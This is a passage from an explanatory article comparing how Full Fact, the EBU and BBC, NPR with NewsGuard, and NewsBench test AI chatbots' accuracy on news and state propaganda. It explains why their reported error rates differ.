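- factuality, which covers accuracy and fair use of the evidence
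- transparency about sources, uncertainty and opinion
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency across days and different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on matters that are important to democracy

The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of them accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their faults were more often in the details, such as presenting old figures or policies as current. Several also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations.

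The EBU and BBC's graders found the same kind of overgeneralisation. In answer to a question about bird flu, ChatGPT said there were seven cases in "the UK and Europe", but that was the number for the UK alone. Checking only whether the number appears in a reliable source would miss this error.

Because Full Fact repeats its questions, it can detect when a chatbot answers the same question inconsistently, which the other tests can't distinguish from ordinary inaccuracy. A chatbot that gets 20% of answers wrong in a test that asks each question once might always fail on the same fifth of the questions, or it might fail on any question one day in five. A user who asks again would often get a correct answer in the second case but never in the first. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually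 produces a better response, which suggests that at least some errors are intermittent.

Full Fact can cover only a limited number of subjects because it asks its questions daily and grades the answers by hand. If five chatbots answered 22 questions every day for ten weeks, they would produce 7,700 answers, but to only 22 questions. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the results about how chatbots handle those questions, but less about how they handle British news in general. However, anyone who disagrees with a verdict can look up the question and the benchmark answer, whereas NewsBench's announcement provides these for only a few examples.

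Full Fact reached a harsher verdict with a different design earlier in 2026. From February, its reporters asked chatbots about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models they asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. These questions were harder because they concerned claims dubious enough for a fact checker to investigate, and the chatbots couldn't yet find Full Fact's article. The error rate also can't be calculated without the number of questions asked.

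### False claims from Russia, China and Iran

NPR and NewsGuard began with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, producing 180 answers.

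NPR then checked whether each answer began with a correct yes or no or by challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer passed only if it met all three criteria. An answer that met none was a complete failure, and one that met only one or two was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. On average, the chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time.

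The muddled category matters because a correction near the end of an answer may not help much. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such story. A pro-Russian network had faked a video in the magazine's name. The warning that there was no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

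Unlike the other three teams, NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. For this comparison it counted only complete failures to challenge a false claim. A search engine passed if even one relevant link on its first page did not repeat the falsehood. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results did worse overall than the links. Google's summaries rejected most of the false claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to reject most of them. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on at most 14 answers.

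Google objected that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The objection about context is stronger for muddled answers, although a reader who stops after the opening paragraph would miss any context further down. How rarely people ask the questions would matter if NPR had claimed to measure accuracy in everyday use, but the test measures how chatbots respond to known propaganda.

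After NPR shared some failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If a benchmark's questions are public, a company can fix its answers to them without improving its answers to similar questions. Full Fact could guard against this by publishing some of its questions and keeping others private for later comparison.

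### Which differences the designs can explain

The tests report different error rates partly because they differ in how serious an error must be to count. NewsBench fails an answer on accuracy for any verifiable mistake, including a stock price that is a few dollars off. The EBU and BBC's 20% figure includes only inaccuracies that could materially mislead someone, and NPR checked the central claims but not every sentence. NewsBench can therefore report a higher rate of factual errors than the EBU and BBC even if the newer chatbots are more accurate.

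The choice of questions probably has a larger effect. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU and BBC's graders found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The average was about 15% for the six easiest questions and 44% for the six hardest. The chatbots and the standard were the same, so a team that asked only the hard questions could report nearly three times the failure rate of a team that asked only the easy ones.

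Stories that change quickly tend to be harder for chatbots, but the question format matters too. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting, and the best chatbot got more than 90% right when the questions were multiple-choice. This is compatible with NewsBench's 44% error rate on breaking news, because a long answer to a NewsBench prompt fails if any detail is wrong, while a multiple-choice question tests one fact and shows the correct answer among the options.

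NPR's questions were easier in one respect, because a chatbot mainly had to recognise that a single claim was false. NPR describes research by Morgan Wack at the University of Zurich which suggests that chatbots do worse when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. They might therefore do worse on propaganda that fact checkers have not yet investigated, as Full Fact's earlier trial also suggests.

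The tests also treat state-controlled media differently. Forum AI counts any citation to such an outlet as a flaw, while NPR found that chatbots generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. NPR's comparison is useful to a reader deciding whether to replace Google with a chatbot, but an AI company trying to improve its choice of sources needs to know how often its chatbot cites these outlets at all. However, NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have caused the errors, or there may have been fewer reliable articles about the claims on which Claude failed.

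Differences in test design are harder to separate from progress over time. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated falsehoods in about a third of their answers, while a quarter of answers failed NPR's test a year later. But NewsGuard also used malicious prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, according to TechBriefly (2025), and NPR did not. NPR also failed muddled answers that NewsGuard might have passed. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the two figures are weak evidence of improvement. The BBC's drop from 51% to 37% is better evidence because both figures come from the BBC's own ratings.

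All four chatbots in NewsBench received the same prompts, so differences in the questions can't explain the gaps in their error rates. ChatGPT had errors in 9% of its answers and Claude in 41%. Answer length could explain part of this gap, but if every claim were equally likely to be wrong, Claude's answers would need more than five times as many claims as ChatGPT's to explain all of it. ChatGPT may make fewer mistakes per claim, or the judges may miss more of its mistakes. Experts could check by grading a random sample of each chatbot's answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.
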